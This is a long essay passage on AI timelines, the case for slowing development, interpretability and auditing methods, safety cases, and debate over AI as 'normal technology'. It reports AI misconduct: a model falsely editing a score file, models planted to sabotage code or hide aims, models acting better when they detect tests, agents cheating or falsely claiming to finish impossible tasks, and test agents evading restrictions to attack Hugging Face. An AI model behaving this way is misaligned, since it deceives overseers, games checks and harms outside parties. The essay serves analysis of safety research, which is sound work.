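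The time to understanding may be uncertain too. If it has its own log standard deviation t and is independent of the time to the threshold, √(s² + t²) replaces s in the formula. Someone who is fairly sure that AI will take about 15 years (s = 0.3), but very unsure whether understanding will take 10 (t = 0.8), should put the chance that AI arrives first at 32%, rather than the 9% they would get by ignoring the second uncertainty. So even a confident forecast of when AI will arrive can leave a substantial chance that it arrives before we understand it.

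The last column of the table also shows the effect of a two-year delay in AI, because postponing the threshold by two years changes the chance by as much as finishing the research two years sooner. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would use the time for interpretability, alignment, testing and more careful operations. In this model, two years make a large difference only if the forecast is fairly precise and understanding would otherwise arrive at about the same time as the threshold. With a median of 5 years and s = 1, reducing the chance to 10% would take an 8.6-year delay.

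The model understates the benefit of short delays in one respect, because it assigns no value to partial understanding. Amodei argues that every advance in interpretability helps developers find more of their models' problems. The model also assumes that AI doesn't affect interpretability research, although AI that speeds up the development of new models could speed up that research too.

None of these percentages is the chance of a disaster, because a system that nobody understands may be harmless. If 20% of such systems would be dangerous, a 34% chance that AI arrives first means about a 7% chance that a dangerous system arrives first.

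### Waiting for better evidence

Uncertainty can also seem like a reason to wait. If the threshold is decades away, early rules may target the wrong technology, and later researchers will know more and have better tools. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025) calls this problem an "evidence dilemma". Acting early on limited evidence could produce useless or harmful measures, but waiting for strong evidence could leave society unprotected, especially if a risk grows suddenly.

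Yudkowsky replies that the evidence people are waiting for will never be clear enough. He describes a 1968 experiment in which groups of three students filled in questionnaires as smoke entered the room. Five of the eight groups didn't report it, even when they were coughing. A student alone reacted 75% of the time, but a student with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people hesitate because they fear looking foolish in front of others. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but everyone hears it and knows that leaving is acceptable.

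He expects no such alarm for AGI, because people can explain away every sign. When a computer won at chess, for example, they could say that chess was easier than expected. Even the leading experts may not know how close they are. In 1901, two years before he achieved powered flight, Wilbur Wright said it was fifty years away. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one.

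These examples are selective, since the founders of AI made the opposite mistake and expected human-level machines decades too early. But they are reasonably good evidence that experts feel much the same when an invention is fifty years away as when it is two years away. Yudkowsky's argument requires only that, not that forecasts of a distant date are usually wrong.

Events in 2026 have confirmed one part of the essay and weakened another. Researchers looking at GPT-6 Astra still disagree about whether AGI exists, as the essay would lead us to expect. The essay predicted that nobody would be able to discuss AGI as imminent and act on it without risking embarrassment. But the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI now publicly call for a slower pace, and more than a thousand employees have signed a letter about it, so fear of embarrassment is probably a much smaller obstacle than it was. Disagreement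 about the evidence and competition between companies remain obstacles.

Yudkowsky also repeats a comparison by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers saw an alien spaceship and knew it would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. Yudkowsky adds that anyone who preferred to wait should have a schedule of what to do and when, or they would be procrastinating. The comparison makes a good case for starting research but not for stopping AI development, because the aliens would come whatever people did, and preparing for them wouldn't require giving up anything valuable they might bring.

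Irving, like Sarma and colleagues, gives a more practical reason not to wait for agreement, which is that the disagreements may last until events show who is right. Irving expects that to be too late to change course.

Their point is strongest when waiting for evidence means that companies continue to scale in the meantime. A company could instead postpone the next step while it gathers evidence. That delay is worthwhile if

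p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the next step would cause a disaster, d is the chance that the delay would reveal the danger in time to prevent the disaster, L is the loss if the disaster happens, and c is the cost of the delay. If p is 2% and d is 25%, the delay is worthwhile when L is more than 200 times c.

People who want to wait for better evidence before acting are right when d is close to zero. A pause in which nobody learns anything only postpones the danger, which is essentially Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023. Anyone proposing a delay should therefore say what researchers would do during it and which results would end it.

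### Would this forbid any new technology?

If L is human extinction and someone treats it as a nearly infinite loss, the inequality would justify almost any delay, even to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster. People could have used this reasoning against many inventions that turned out well.

Sarma and colleagues take this problem seriously when they compare the consequences of preparing too late and too early. The usual argument for preparing early is that being unprepared would be far worse. If transformative AI comes in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, dangerous capabilities could spread without safeguards. If it comes in 2050, society will merely have invested early in skilled staff and in ways to test and monitor AI, which are useful anyway.

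But Sarma and colleagues warn that precautions can do harm that is easy to overlook. Badly designed rules could favour large companies over new ones, restrict openly shared models and weaken the use of AI for defence. Such rules could also discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that people never attempted. They also write that the appeal to unequal costs, taken to extremes, could justify nearly any amount of precautionary spending.

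Past warnings give some support to this worry. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* points out that some people now at Anthropic were concerned in 2019 about GPT-2, which seems quaint today. That warning was a false alarm, but it did little harm, because OpenAI postponed the full release by only about nine months. The paper also notes that a pause would be convenient for a company whose revenue would keep coming in while its competitors stood still. That is a good reason not to rely on Anthropic's word alone, though the company has delayed its own next model without requiring anyone else to do the same.

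Requiring evidence for p is one way to keep the argument from forbidding everything. Nobody should hold back a technology merely because they can imagine a disaster. For AI, the evidence includes a way that training might produce dangerous aims, and cases in which agents have already broken into computers without being told to. This makes AI very different from an invention whose only known danger is that its effects are new, though it doesn't establish a 50% chance of extinction.

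Society has also long required evidence before allowing new products. Diario TI reports that Amodei wants compulsory rules for AI like those for aircraft and medicines. Such rules delay new medicines but don't forbid them. The comparison is less helpful for deciding what counts as evidence, because regulators know roughly what a clinical trial can show, but nobody has an equivalent test for a model's aims.

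This makes the standard of proof crucial. If a law required companies to prove that a new model had no dangerous aims, no company could do so today, and conditional scaling would amount to a stop. If it required only that safety improve along with capability, companies could keep scaling but would argue about how much improvement was enough. thezvi supports mandatory testing but worries that the tests would not constrain companies.

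Sarma and colleagues are also cautious about thresholds that trigger action automatically. AI has passed professional exams and scored near-perfectly on benchmarks designed to last for years, but neither led to dramatic changes in policy. They recommend planning security measures for the shorter plausible timelines and basing them on demonstrated capabilities, including those of unreleased models.

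Their reasoning about unequal losses works well for such precautions, because testing capacity would be useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. It is harder to apply to a stop. If the danger turned out to be small or distant, people would have lost years of the medicines and economic growth that AI might have brought, and gained only what researchers had learned in the meantime.

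## How well today's models are understood

People who want to slow AI down argue that nobody understands today's models well enough to rule out dangerous aims. But researchers can read and alter some of what happens inside a model, and AI systems now do part of this research. Whether this understanding is enough depends on what people need to understand.

### Prediction, explanation and assurance

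Prediction means knowing what a model will do. Explanation means knowing which internal process causes that behavior. Assurance means having shown that a dangerous property, such as a lasting aim to gain power, is absent.

Understanding a model in one way doesn't guarantee understanding it in others. Developers can predict a model's average loss quite well without being able to explain any particular answer, and a researcher might explain exactly how a model adds two numbers without learning anything about its aims.

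The argument for caution needs assurance, because a dangerous aim might affect behaviour only in rare situations that nobody has tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share r of cases. The chance that it passes n independent tests is

(1 − r)ⁿ,

which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests, a tester can be fairly confident that r is below 0.03%, but that still allows up to 3,000 harmful acts in ten million uses. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Models sometimes recognise a test and may behave better because of it, according to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026).

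Searching inside the model could provide stronger evidence, but only if the search is good at finding what it looks for. Let p be the chance of a dangerous aim before the search, and d the chance that the search would find such an aim if it existed. If the search finds nothing, the remaining chance is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

If the chance starts at 20%, a clean search lowers it to 11% when d is 50%, 2.4% when d is 90%, and 0.25% when d is 99%. Someone who doesn't know d can't say how reassuring the result is.

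### Breaking a model's activity into features

As a model processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because it plays a part in representing many different concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the whole list as a sum of a few patterns, called features:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here x is the list of activations, each d is the pattern for one feature, and each f is zero or a positive number showing how strongly that feature is active. Training adjusts the autoencoder to reduce

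|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ),

where x̂ is the sum above. The first part penalises differences from the real activations. The second, whose weight λ the researchers choose, penalises having many features active at once. Researchers then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and work out what they have in common.

With this and similar methods, researchers have found internal patterns for concepts as different as the Golden Gate Bridge, desperation and the length of a line of text. But *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper Anthropic published in July 2026, notes that training an autoencoder takes a lot of computation and that someone still has to interpret each feature. The sum of the features also never matches the activations exactly. A dangerous aim could be in the part the features leave out, or in a feature that researchers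 have misread.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders were worse at spotting harmful requests than a linear probe, a simple detector trained to recognise one chosen concept. The team then gave autoencoders less priority and turned to more practical aims. A tool that does worse than a simple detector on a known danger is unlikely to be dependable on unknown ones, though the result doesn't show that the features autoencoders find are meaningless. Probes are limited too, because each detects only a concept that someone chose in advance.

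Attribution graphs use features to trace how a model reaches one answer. For a prompt such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", researchers list the active features and estimate how much each one contributes to the features in later layers and to the answer. After they remove the weak links, the remaining diagram might lead from web-spinning to spiders to eight. They can then suppress the spider feature and see whether the answer changes.

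Each graph explains one answer to one prompt, and any faults in the features carry over into the graph. When Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025, its researchers got a satisfying explanation for only a minority of the prompts they tried. Even if they had explained every answer, the graphs would not have shown an aim that those prompts didn't trigger.

### Reading unspoken words inside Claude

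*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a cheaper method, the Jacobian lens. A small change to the activations in one layer alters the chance that the model will produce each word, either immediately or later in the text. The researchers averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts, which gave them a table of numbers, J, for every layer. To read a list of activations h, they calculate

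softmax(W · norm(Jh)).

W is the part of the model that converts its final state into a score for each token. Norm adjusts the scale, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The most probable tokens form a short list of words that the activations make the model more likely to say, even if it never says them.

On the prompt about web-spinning, "spider" appeared in the list, although neither the question nor the answer contains the word. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. This shows that the pattern helps produce the answer and isn't merely correlated with it.

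In a larger test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. They split the model's representation of each concept into a part made of these word patterns and a remainder. When they swapped in the word part of another concept, that concept became one of the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped in the remainder, even though the remainder contained about 93% of the variation. When they suppressed the word patterns, Claude still wrote fluently, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

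The lens has also detected signs of misconduct. In a pre-release audit, Claude Opus 4.6 edited a score file instead of improving the system it was supposed to work on, and the readout showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. For another model, which researchers had trained to sabotage code, the readout showed "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud" at the start of answers to ordinary requests, even where the code looked normal.

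These are among the best examples so far of reading something like an intention inside a model. But in both cases people could know of the problem without the lens, because the edit was visible in the first case and researchers had planted the aim in the second. Such words are harder to interpret when nobody knows the truth, since a model might represent "fraud" because it is planning fraud or because it has noticed it.

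The word patterns never account for more than 10% of the variation in Claude's activations. The rest includes most of the model's routine processing, though it isn't necessarily nine times as important. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", Claude named French as the language of a Spanish passage but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A harmful habit that training had strongly reinforced might bypass the word patterns in the same way. The researchers say they are not comfortable claiming that the lens is sufficient for monitoring. They also can't make sense of some readouts, and a plan may not appear clearly if its main idea has no single-token name.

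AI Impacts had asked about a related kind of understanding in 2023. Its question was whether users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to know the "true reasons" for a choice, meaning that the AI correctly explains its internal decision-making in terms people can follow. Grace and colleagues report that 26% of respondents thought this very unlikely and 35% unlikely. Another 20% gave even odds, 15% thought it likely and 5% very likely. (AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the number of respondents as 912 but puts "very unlikely" at 5%. That is probably a slip, because the answers would then add up to only 80%.)

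The doubters seem to be right so far. Claude can often report its word patterns, but it has much less access to the rest of its processing, so its account of a routine choice may be wrong. Respondents were more hopeful about 2043. The median answer was a 50% chance that at least some leading systems would explain their actions accurately in that year. This condition is easier to meet, since one trustworthy system would be enough.

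### Searching for aims that researchers have planted

Researchers can find out how often a search succeeds by planting an aim in a model and challenging others to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to discover what was wrong. The three teams that succeeded could examine the model's internals and training data. The fourth team failed, but it could only talk to the model.

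Three successes in four attempts is encouraging, but it is consistent with a true success rate from about 20% to 99%. The successful teams could also search the training data, so interpretability alone doesn't explain their success.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made such tests much broader. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and trained them not to confess when asked. They then had an AI investigator search for the behaviour using different sets of tools, to compare how well the tools worked.

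Its success varied greatly with how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations, and better training against confession made auditing harder still. A detection rate measured on one kind of model may therefore be badly wrong for another. Assurance depends on the detection rate for aims that arise by accident in ordinary training. Nobody can measure that rate directly, because nobody has a list of models known to have such aims.

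Auditors of a model with a planted flaw also know there is something to find. In a real audit they wouldn't know that, so they would have to decide when to stop looking.

### Building a safety case

A developer that can't prove a model has no dangerous aim may still be able to make a good argument that the model is safe to use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries.

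*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), an early framework, lists four kinds of argument that an AI system is safe. A developer could argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, or that the model is trustworthy even though it could do harm. For much more powerful systems, the developer could rely on the judgement of credible AI advisers.

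People can safely use a model they don't understand if it is too weak to do serious damage or can't get past its safeguards. These arguments, from inability and control, don't require assurance about the model's aims, which is a real limit on the case for caution. But inability is harder to argue as models improve, and the July attack on Hugging Face showed that safeguards can fail. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that OpenAI's own evaluations found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. As the arguments from inability and control weaken, a developer has to rely more on the model's trustworthiness, which does require assurance about its aims. Relying on AI advisers doesn't remove this requirement, because somebody must first establish that the advisers are trustworthy.

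Safety cases also have to combine different kinds of evidence, and in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect some of the worst mistakes at this step. If three checks each miss a dangerous aim 20% of the time and their failures are independent, all three will miss it 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. If all three rest on the same false assumption, they could all miss it 20% of the time. A safety case that assumed independence could then understate the chance of a miss by a factor of 25, even if every check was reported accurately.

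In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Bowkis and colleagues of the UK AI Security Institute argue that alignment lacks safe feedback of this kind, because developers might discover that a safety case was overconfident only by releasing a dangerous model. Their argument applies most strongly to irreversible failures. Developers have already learned from smaller ones, including the July attack.

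### AI systems that do alignment research

Claude now leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development, so AI might also speed up the work of making models safe. In early work, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built agents that outperformed people at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). Zhang, Sleight and Benton reduced models' flattery, political bias and vulnerability to some attacks on safeguards, with minimal human help (*A3*, 2026).

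The broadest test came in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems to fix in small open models, including deception, leaking private information and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tested each one for about half an hour on a single chip, and shared the results.

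On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that went from 40% to 91% would have closed 85% of the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean across several benchmarks, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on one and 5% on another would score 20%, not the ordinary average of 42.5%. This discouraged them from fixing one benchmark and neglecting the others.

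The best methods improved all ten behaviours, and the gains extended to a benchmark the agents had never seen. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers 20%, according to Anthropic. The comparison favours the agents, because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours to propose an idea and couldn't test or revise it, while each winning AI method was the best of roughly 150. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. The agents were still much cheaper, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a person.

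As a side effect, the models became somewhat worse at following instructions in all ten cases, and a model could have dropped around ten points on the test for lost abilities and still passed. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method hoping for a lucky score, though none of the reported methods came from cheating.

These agents changed how models behave without having to explain why the models had behaved as they did. This is useful when a failure is easy to measure, but it gives no assurance about failures that have no benchmark. For example, a developer could fix every form of deception it tests for while the model still deceives in some other way.

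Bowkis and colleagues think automated research could make the unmeasured failures harder to find. AIs that do research are trained to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people don't notice. An AI might also make mistakes that no human reviewer would expect, such as giving a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. And if many agents share the same training, they may repeat the same mistake across many studies.

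When developers gave Claude Opus 4.7 coding problems that had no solution, it tried to cheat 45% of the time. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible coding task in 29% of samples. People can catch these cases because they know the tasks are impossible, but they would not know the answer in advance when checking an argument that a new model has no dangerous aims.

With AI help, prediction and explanation will probably keep up with new models better than assurance will. Chen and colleagues point out that developers can measure a gain in capability within hours, but some serious failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. For this reason, they think safety could improve more slowly than capability, even if both keep improving.

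### Do researchers need larger models?

If researchers could learn everything they need from small models, developers would have no safety reason to build larger ones. The automated fixes are some evidence that lessons from small models carry over. Chen and colleagues developed the fixes on models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and the fixes still worked for all ten problems on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But a hundredfold increase in size would take about three steps of 4.7 times, and nobody has shown that a fix survives all three. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the gains last through extensive further training.

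In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it raised the model's score on a safety audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. A weaker model can therefore help align a stronger one, at least when the gap is small and an audit can measure success.

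The Jacobian lens also works outside Claude. Anthropic reports that Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open model. The method is the main thing that carries over. Researchers have to recalculate the lens for each new model, and a list of one model's features doesn't describe another's.

Some of what researchers want to study is weaker or missing in small models. The smallest versions of GPT-3 couldn't add three-digit numbers, so studying them could not have shown how the largest version does it. When instructed to hold a concept in mind while copying unrelated text, larger Claude models tended to do so more reliably than smaller ones. Anthropic's researchers don't know whether much smaller models have an equally rich set of word patterns, a poorer one or none. Chen and colleagues left out benchmarks on which a small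 model scored close to zero, because it might lack the ability being tested. That was sensible, but their successes therefore provide little evidence about problems that begin only at larger sizes.

Small training runs can reduce the risk of a large one. In August 2026 OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs to assess how its models behaved and to validate its safeguards. Such runs can reveal existing faults, but they can't rule out ones that appear only at full scale.

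Existing models contain far more than anyone has explained, so interpretability research could continue for years without larger ones. But assurance concerns a particular model, and nobody can examine a model before it exists, so "understand first, then scale" is impossible if it means being sure about the next model before training begins. In a workable version, developers would finish examining each model before releasing it or using it to build a successor. They would also need to inspect it during training, since OpenAI says the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

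### Amodei's target for 2027

In his 2025 essay on interpretability, Amodei said that Anthropic aimed to have methods by 2027 that could reliably detect most problems in models. Since then, researchers have found aims planted in models, read words that a model does not output but that influence its answers, and used the lens in an audit of a real product. This progress is faster than the pessimists in the 2023 survey might have expected.

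But "most problems" refers to a detection rate, and nobody knows that rate for problems that researchers did not plant. AuditBench suggests that it varies too much for a single number to be useful, and Anthropic's own researchers decline to call their newest tool sufficient. As of December 2026, the target looks reachable for some well-defined faults but unlikely to be met for hidden aims in general. Meeting it would not by itself provide assurance. In the earlier example, a method that detects 60% of dangerous aims, which counts as "most", would lower the chance of one from 20% to only 9% if it found nothing.

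## The view that change will be slower

Some people doubt that AI will overtake humans soon, for two separate reasons. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think AI will take decades to transform society even if models improve very fast. Yann LeCun, who founded Facebook's AI research laboratory, and the AI critic Gary Marcus think language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence, however large they become.

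A person can hold either view without the other. Someone might expect language models to match experts by 2028 and still expect offices to change slowly. Someone else might think language models will never match experts, but expect a better design to transform the economy within a few years of its discovery.

### From a better model to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their position in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. Their main claim is that a better model has little effect until developers turn it into products, people learn to use them and organisations rearrange their work. Each stage has its own speed. Most of the examples below come from *AI as Normal Technology*, and Narayanan presented them at a World Bank conference.

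| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Limited compute, and researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Unreliability, and the cost of mistakes in real use |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Time to learn new habits and discover the risks |
| Adaptation | Factories redesigned around electric power | Organisations, laws and social norms |

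Self-driving cars show how far products can lag behind methods. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself, because losing a practice game harms no one. The makers of self-driving cars also relied on repeated practice, but a mistake on the road could kill someone, so they had to move to harder conditions gradually, over more than two decades.

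Tests can also miss faults that matter in practice. The health-software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports that Kapoor and Narayanan have since co-written a paper proposing that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy.

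Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so AI may have to learn it separately in each workplace. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that this would take decades only if AI kept needing far more examples than people do. Some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, so learning to drive doesn't inherently take twenty years. This is a good objection to treating the delay as a fixed limit, but it doesn't show when AI will learn as efficiently as a teenager.

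### How much people use AI

In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, which sounds like very fast adoption. Most used it rarely, though, and it assisted only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours. The study behind these figures, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite, put the resulting rise in labour productivity at 0.125–0.875%. Those ranges fit a simple formula:

rise in productivity = share of hours using AI × gain in those hours

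The productivity gain in AI-assisted hours works out to 25%. If better models doubled that gain to 50% while use stayed at 3.5% of hours, overall productivity would rise by 1.75%. If the gain stayed at 25% but use spread to 35% of hours, overall productivity would rise by 8.75%. The two factors aren't independent, since better models also attract more use, but the calculation explains why Narayanan and Kapoor pay more attention to hours of use than to benchmark scores.

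Surveys of companies often measure only whether they use AI at all, so a firm with one enthusiastic employee can count the same as one that has reorganised around AI. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey, the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025, and it has kept growing. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 88% of responding organisations used AI regularly in at least one part of the business, but only 39% reported any effect on company-wide operating profit.

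Even programming, where AI is strongest, shows the same pattern. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity far more than it increased software releases. One would expect this if writing code were only one of the things holding releases back, and people still had to decide what to build, test it and approve it.

The two camps cite very different figures on doctors' use of AI. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, cites an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Neither figure measures how often doctors followed the advice, which matters more for patients.

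The newsletter also disputes a popular sign of rapid adoption, ChatGPT's 100 million users within two months. Those were people keen to try something new, and a year later the total had apparently reached only 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. But use rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. That example also supports the view that change will be faster, because a change in the product led people to use models they had been slow to choose themselves.

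The wider economy fits the slower view so far. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about jobs. He points out that American growth has been average, unemployment is below 5%, and employment and wages are rising even in some occupations that seemed vulnerable. But he is much more worried than they are about AI's dangers.

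### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think that "superintelligence" is a misleading idea. What matters for society is power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools and knowledge. AI is another such tool, so the right comparison is between AI and people who use it.

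They draw two predictions from this. Trained people, especially when working in teams with simple software, will remain about as good as AI at forecasting events such as elections, because much of the remaining error comes from chance. AI will also be no better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. An AI's success at raising money for charity wouldn't refute the second prediction, since people often give willingly.

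The AI Futures Project answers with a joke comparing intelligence to size. A jumbo jet is plainly larger than a human, even though one could argue that "larger than a human" is meaningless because a long, thin snake might be larger or smaller than a person depending on the measure. Intelligence may likewise be hard to define in close cases but obvious in extreme ones.

This is a fair reply to the claim that superintelligence is incoherent. It does not refute the claim about power, because a brilliant system still needs access to money, machines or people before it can do much. In practice, its power would depend on how reliably people can withhold that access.

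### Planning without a forecast of superintelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of similar cases, and poker players can calculate odds from the rules. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no such record or precise model, so their estimates are personal judgements and can differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people reject.

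They mainly argue against nonproliferation, meaning policies that keep powerful AI in few hands, such as licences to build models or bans on publishing them. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to Thompson, they argue that nuclear controls work partly because enriched uranium is hard to obtain, whereas the techniques for building AI are widely known. They think restrictions would delay the spread of a new capability by a few months at most. Stricter enforcement would require more and more control over research, and a few protected companies would become single points of failure.

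They prefer resilience, which means making harm from shocks less likely and less severe. For cyberattacks, this includes helping schools, hospitals and power companies find their own weaknesses before attackers do. For biological weapons, it includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. Other measures include protecting whistleblowers, requiring companies to report failures and hiring more technical experts into government.

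Most of these policies would be useful whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2060, a major advantage over policies that depend on an accurate date. But in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some resilience policies are a gamble. Openly releasing models helps defenders and prevents control from concentrating in a few companies, but it could make a superintelligent system harder to contain. They recommend pursuing such policies cautiously and being ready to change course.

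They acknowledge that slow adoption offers little protection against deliberate misuse. A hospital may need years to adopt a system that an attacker can use on the day it is released. Sarma and colleagues similarly suggest that workforce policy, unlike security, can respond to observed changes in jobs and productivity. Evidence that few firms have changed how they work therefore helps a good deal in predicting wages in 2027, but very little in predicting cyberattacks.

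### Change inside the laboratories

AI companies can also adopt their own models almost immediately, because they have skilled staff and few rules to satisfy. Most of the AI Futures Project's forecast depends on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, not by ordinary firms. The Project argues that the boldest users determine how fast change happens, so evidence from cautious hospitals is irrelevant.

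*AI #193*, a November 2026 newsletter issue by thezvi, supports both camps. It reports that Anthropic warned prospective investors in a filing that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. It also includes an OpenAI employee's account that some of America's hundred largest companies don't use coding agents at all. The warning and the anecdote show how AI development could be fast while adoption elsewhere is slow, though neither is a measurement.

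The AI Futures Project also expects AI to speed its own adoption. A general AI system can read instructions and ask questions much as a new employee does, so it can fit into existing work without the expensive integration that older software needed. A superintelligent system might also help to remove regulations that slowed its adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits lie outside the technology, so a better design can't overcome them. Their example is air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of doing so. But they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

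### What the 2026 incidents changed

*How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that, for the test that led to the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had made its models less likely to refuse hacking tasks. Other agents that OpenAI was evaluating had used an old wiki site to communicate despite restrictions, and had attacked a public software repository.

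These events contradict an important part of the original argument. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that AI's risks come from deployment rather than development, and that the speed of development was therefore less worrying. They had also expected organisations to give AI important powers only after it had behaved well in less important work. But in July the models were still in testing, and nobody had given the agents access to Hugging Face.

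Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, accept much of this. They say they paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking. But they think that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and that spending more on control would do more good than spending the same amount on alignment.

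They also see support for their view that danger grows gradually enough for society to react. The agents' behaviour became public while they were still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm, and people reacted fiercely. This is reasonable evidence that warnings can arrive early, but people can count only the incidents they detect, and we can infer little from the capture of clumsy agents about how often more careful ones would be caught.

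The incidents also weaken the case against restricting AI companies. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections is that such rules punish toolmakers for other people's crimes. When a company's own agents attack someone during a test, no one else is to blame, and Narayanan and Kapoor now say that the company should be liable.

### Are language models the wrong design?

LeCun thinks language models lack a good internal model of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan by predicting the results of their actions. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes systems that learn largely by predicting how the world changes, using abstract representations that leave out unpredictable detail.

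He has also argued that errors accumulate as a language model writes, as they do in a task with many steps. If each token has a 0.1% chance of taking the answer irretrievably off course, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of staying correct, and one of 5,000 tokens has less than a 1% chance. But the argument implies a firm limit only if the error rate stays the same and the model can't correct itself. If the error rate falls to a ninth, answers can be about nine times longer and still succeed half the time. METR's time horizons rose by about that factor between o3 and Claude Mythos Preview. The comparison is loose because the horizons measure tasks in human working time, not tokens, but they show no sign of a fixed barrier.

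In January 2022 LeCun made one of his more specific predictions, that no model trained purely on text, however powerful, would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, language models were answering such questions correctly. He could reply that describing a movement is easier than controlling a robot. If a system built around a language model could learn an unfamiliar physical skill with as little practice as a person needs, that would be strong evidence against his view.

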